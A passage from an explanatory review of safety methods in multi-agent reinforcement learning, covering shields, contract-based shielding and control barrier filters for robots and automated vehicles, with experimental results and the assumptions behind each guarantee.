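Halving the number of collisions can still leave many. The team collision limits in the main rover tests ranged from 20 to 75, although episodes lasted at most 80 steps. Such limits would be of little use for robots that break when they collide.

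### Checking every joint action

A central shield blocks unsafe joint actions for the whole team. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build and use one as follows:

1. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must or must not happen over time. One such rule is that two robots must never occupy the same cell.
2. The designer adds a coarse model of the environment, such as how each pair of moves changes the distance between the robots. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety.
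3. Software treats the environment as an opponent in a game and finds all the states from which the shield can keep the robots safe, whatever the environment does.
4. At every step, the shield checks whether the robots' joint action would take them out of these states. If it would, the shield substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few robots' actions as possible, and penalises the robots whose actions it changed.

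If both robots choose to go through the doorway, a shield of this kind can hold one back and let the other through. But if the safety rule forbids only collisions, the shield allows both robots to wait forever.

The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

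Factored shields divide the work by area. In the grid tests, each shield covered a 3-by-3 block of cells and checked only the agents in it. For an agent to move from one block to another, both shields must permit the move; otherwise it stays where it is. Each shield must therefore account for the chance that an agent about to leave will have to stay.

The table compares independent Q-learning (IQL) with CQ-learning, which considers another robot only where it detects a conflict. Each cell gives the number of collisions, then the average number of steps to the target. The collision counts appear to be totals over ten test episodes, averaged over ten training runs, because the average rewards would otherwise be much lower.

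| Map (shortest route) | IQL | CQ-learning | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5 steps) | 20.3 / 30.4 | 0.4 / 8.7 | 0 / 7.0 | 0 / 7.3 |
| Pentagon (10) | 11.6 / 46.6 | 0.2 / 11.0 | 0 / 12.1 | 0 / 13.2 |
| MIT (18) | 0 / 20.8 | 0.9 / 42.9 | 0 / 28.4 | 0 / 30.0 |
| SUNY (10) | 72.6 / 34.8 | 0.3 / 14.0 | 0 / 12.0 | 0 / 14.0 |

The shields prevented every collision and often shortened the routes, perhaps because the agents no longer had to learn from crashes. On the MIT map, independent learners also avoided every collision and took shorter routes than the shielded agents. But nothing guaranteed that result, and independent learners had the most collisions on the SUNY map.

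ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also added factored shields to MADDPG in two navigation tasks with four agents. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents had 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, while the shielded agents had none. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward. Each collision reduced their reward by only 1 point, so they may have earned more by colliding than by avoiding collisions.

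### Actions that are safe only with the right partner

A central shield needs every robot's intended action as input, so it does not fit decentralised execution. If each robot instead has its own shield, and each shield must guard against anything the other robot might do, both shields must block their robots from entering the doorway in case the other robot enters too. The robots are then safe but permanently stuck, although a central shield would allow three of the four combinations of actions.

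*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this example to introduce contracts. A contract gives each robot an obligation. If robot 2's obligation is to wait, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 go. But under this contract, robot 2 can't go even when robot 1 waits.

Before training, software tests each candidate contract in three steps:

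1. It checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It starts with all possible states and repeatedly removes unsuitable ones. A state is unsuitable if a robot has already broken its obligation. It is also unsuitable if there is no way to give each robot a set of permitted actions so that every combination leads to a state that is still on the list.
3. If the starting state remains at the end, the contract passes, and each robot's shield gets its set of permitted actions for every remaining state.

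The software checks all the obligations at once, so robot 1's shield can rely on robot 2's obligation while robot 2's shield relies on robot 1's. Any combination of permitted actions is then safe without further communication. During training, a separate learning rule tries different certified contracts and favours those that bring the team more reward. The robots switch contracts only between episodes.

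One of Adalat and colleagues' six simulated tasks resembles the table-carriers' doorway. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary individual shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways, because either door-holder might leave. If a contract obliges the holders to stay on their plates, the runner's shield can let it through.

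The other tasks were foraging, a warehouse, a railway, route-finding and car-following, each with two or three learning agents. Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods, including IQL, IPPO and MAPPO, and ran each experiment three times. In foraging, 390 of 4,097 candidate contracts passed the test, compared with only 22 of 12,001 in car-following.

In the warehouse, route-finding and door tasks, no set of ordinary individual shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. In the other three tasks, independent learners with contracts earned more reward than those with ordinary shields, and nearly as much as a shielded central controller. Adalat and colleagues show these results as learning curves and don't list final scores. Training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields, not counting the time to find the contracts.

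"Unsafe" has a broad meaning in these tasks. The foraging rule forbids failed attempts to load food, and the warehouse rule forbids blocking a robot that is carrying a requested shelf. Only the car-following task simulates damage from a crash. The results therefore show that contracts can reduce over-caution, but they provide less evidence about whether contracts prevent physical harm.

### Barrier functions for continuous movement

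Shields like these need a finite list of states and actions. For robots that move continuously, control barrier functions apply a similar idea to distances and speeds. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, define the barrier for two disc-shaped robots as

h = (distance between their centres) − (2 × radius + safety margin)

The robots start with h at zero or above, and h never becomes negative if its rate of change always satisfies

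ḣ + αh ≥ 0

If α is 1 per second, two robots may approach each other at up to 0.5 metres per second when h is 0.5 metres, but only 0.1 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres.

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the robots' intended movements that satisfies this condition for every pair. Suppose h is 0.4 metres and two robots are each set to advance towards the other at 0.5 metres per second. Their combined speed of 1 metre per second is too high, so the filter slows each to 0.2 metres per second. If they meet head-on in a doorway, they keep slowing as the gap shrinks, so they don't collide, but neither gets through. To avoid this deadlock in training, Gadipudi and colleagues use a reference controller that also steers sideways.

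*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) identifies two further problems. Many filters treat vehicles as discs, which wastes space in a narrow lane and can cause deadlock. Filters that look only one step ahead may leave a vehicle with no safe action. For example, if α is 2 per second, the condition lets a vehicle with h at 5 metres approach a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. But if the vehicle can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop.

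Xu and colleagues' filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and uses the smallest predicted gap as the barrier. It permits an action only if braking would remain a safe fallback afterward. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, then calculates its own correction. The method splits each pair's safety condition between the two vehicles, so the pair stays safe if both satisfy their parts.

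In simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented every collision that unsafe learned policies would otherwise have caused. Existing filters either allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or applied full braking much more often. Xu and colleagues also compared their vehicles with recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout. The vehicles using the filter had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers'.

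### Removing the filter after training

A central filter becomes slower as the team grows because the number of robot pairs increases, reaching 190 for twenty robots. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per correction for a team of that size, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot to run its own policy. They therefore wanted to use the filter only in training.

Robots trained with a filter and a standard actor-critic method collided in 98 per cent of episodes when the filter was simply switched off. The filter had corrected their unsafe actions before anything went wrong, so the critic had learned to overvalue those actions.

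In Gadipudi and colleagues' remedy, the robots learn only from the corrected actions they carried out, not from the ones they originally proposed. They also learn to copy what the filter would do in artificial near-collision states. A computer generates these states, so the robots don't have to get into danger to collect them.

Robots whose policies used only nearby observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes. A third of those episodes had only one robot, so 1,200 tested coordination. Zero collisions in 1,200 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1 in 400. In the same local-observation tests, robots trained with an earlier method that penalises unsafe actions during filtered training collided in up to 44 per cent of episodes.

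The new method was no safer when its policies observed the whole scene. With three robots and four obstacles, these policies had collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes. Policies with local observations had none, although about 5 to 7 per cent of their robots failed to reach their goals. A policy trained with three robots remained collision-free in teams of up to eight. It could also run in teams of twenty, but with some collisions.

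Gadipudi and colleagues also proved that small errors can do only limited harm. If a policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α. For example, if α is 1 per second and the safety margin is 0.1 metres, robots never collide as long as they stay less than 0.1 metres per second over the permitted speed.

### What the guarantees assume

| Safeguard | What it promises | Main assumptions | Tested on physical robots? |
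|---|---|---|---|
| E2C | average cost near a limit | accurate estimates of future costs | no |
| Central and factored shields | no violation at any step | a correct safety model; the shields know all relevant positions and intended actions | no |
| Contracts | no violation at any step | an exact safety model; each robot can work out its permitted actions from its own observations | no |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | no violation at any step | vehicles move as predicted and start where they can still avoid a collision; all cooperate and share data without delay | no |
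| Gadipudi and colleagues' trained policy | a limit on how far robots enter the safety margin, and on the probability of collision | robots respond as modelled; the artificial states cover those the robots meet in use | yes, with up to five small quadrotors |

Some of these assumptions are hard to meet outside a simulator. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres during a 0.2-second communication delay, which could use up its whole safety margin. A human driver who broadcasts nothing violates the assumption of cooperation.

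Limited views cause similar problems for shields. Amato describes a method that builds separate shields for robots that observe different things and can't communicate. No algorithm can solve this problem in every case, so the method sometimes reports failure. A designer would then have to add communication, relax the safety rule or change the task.
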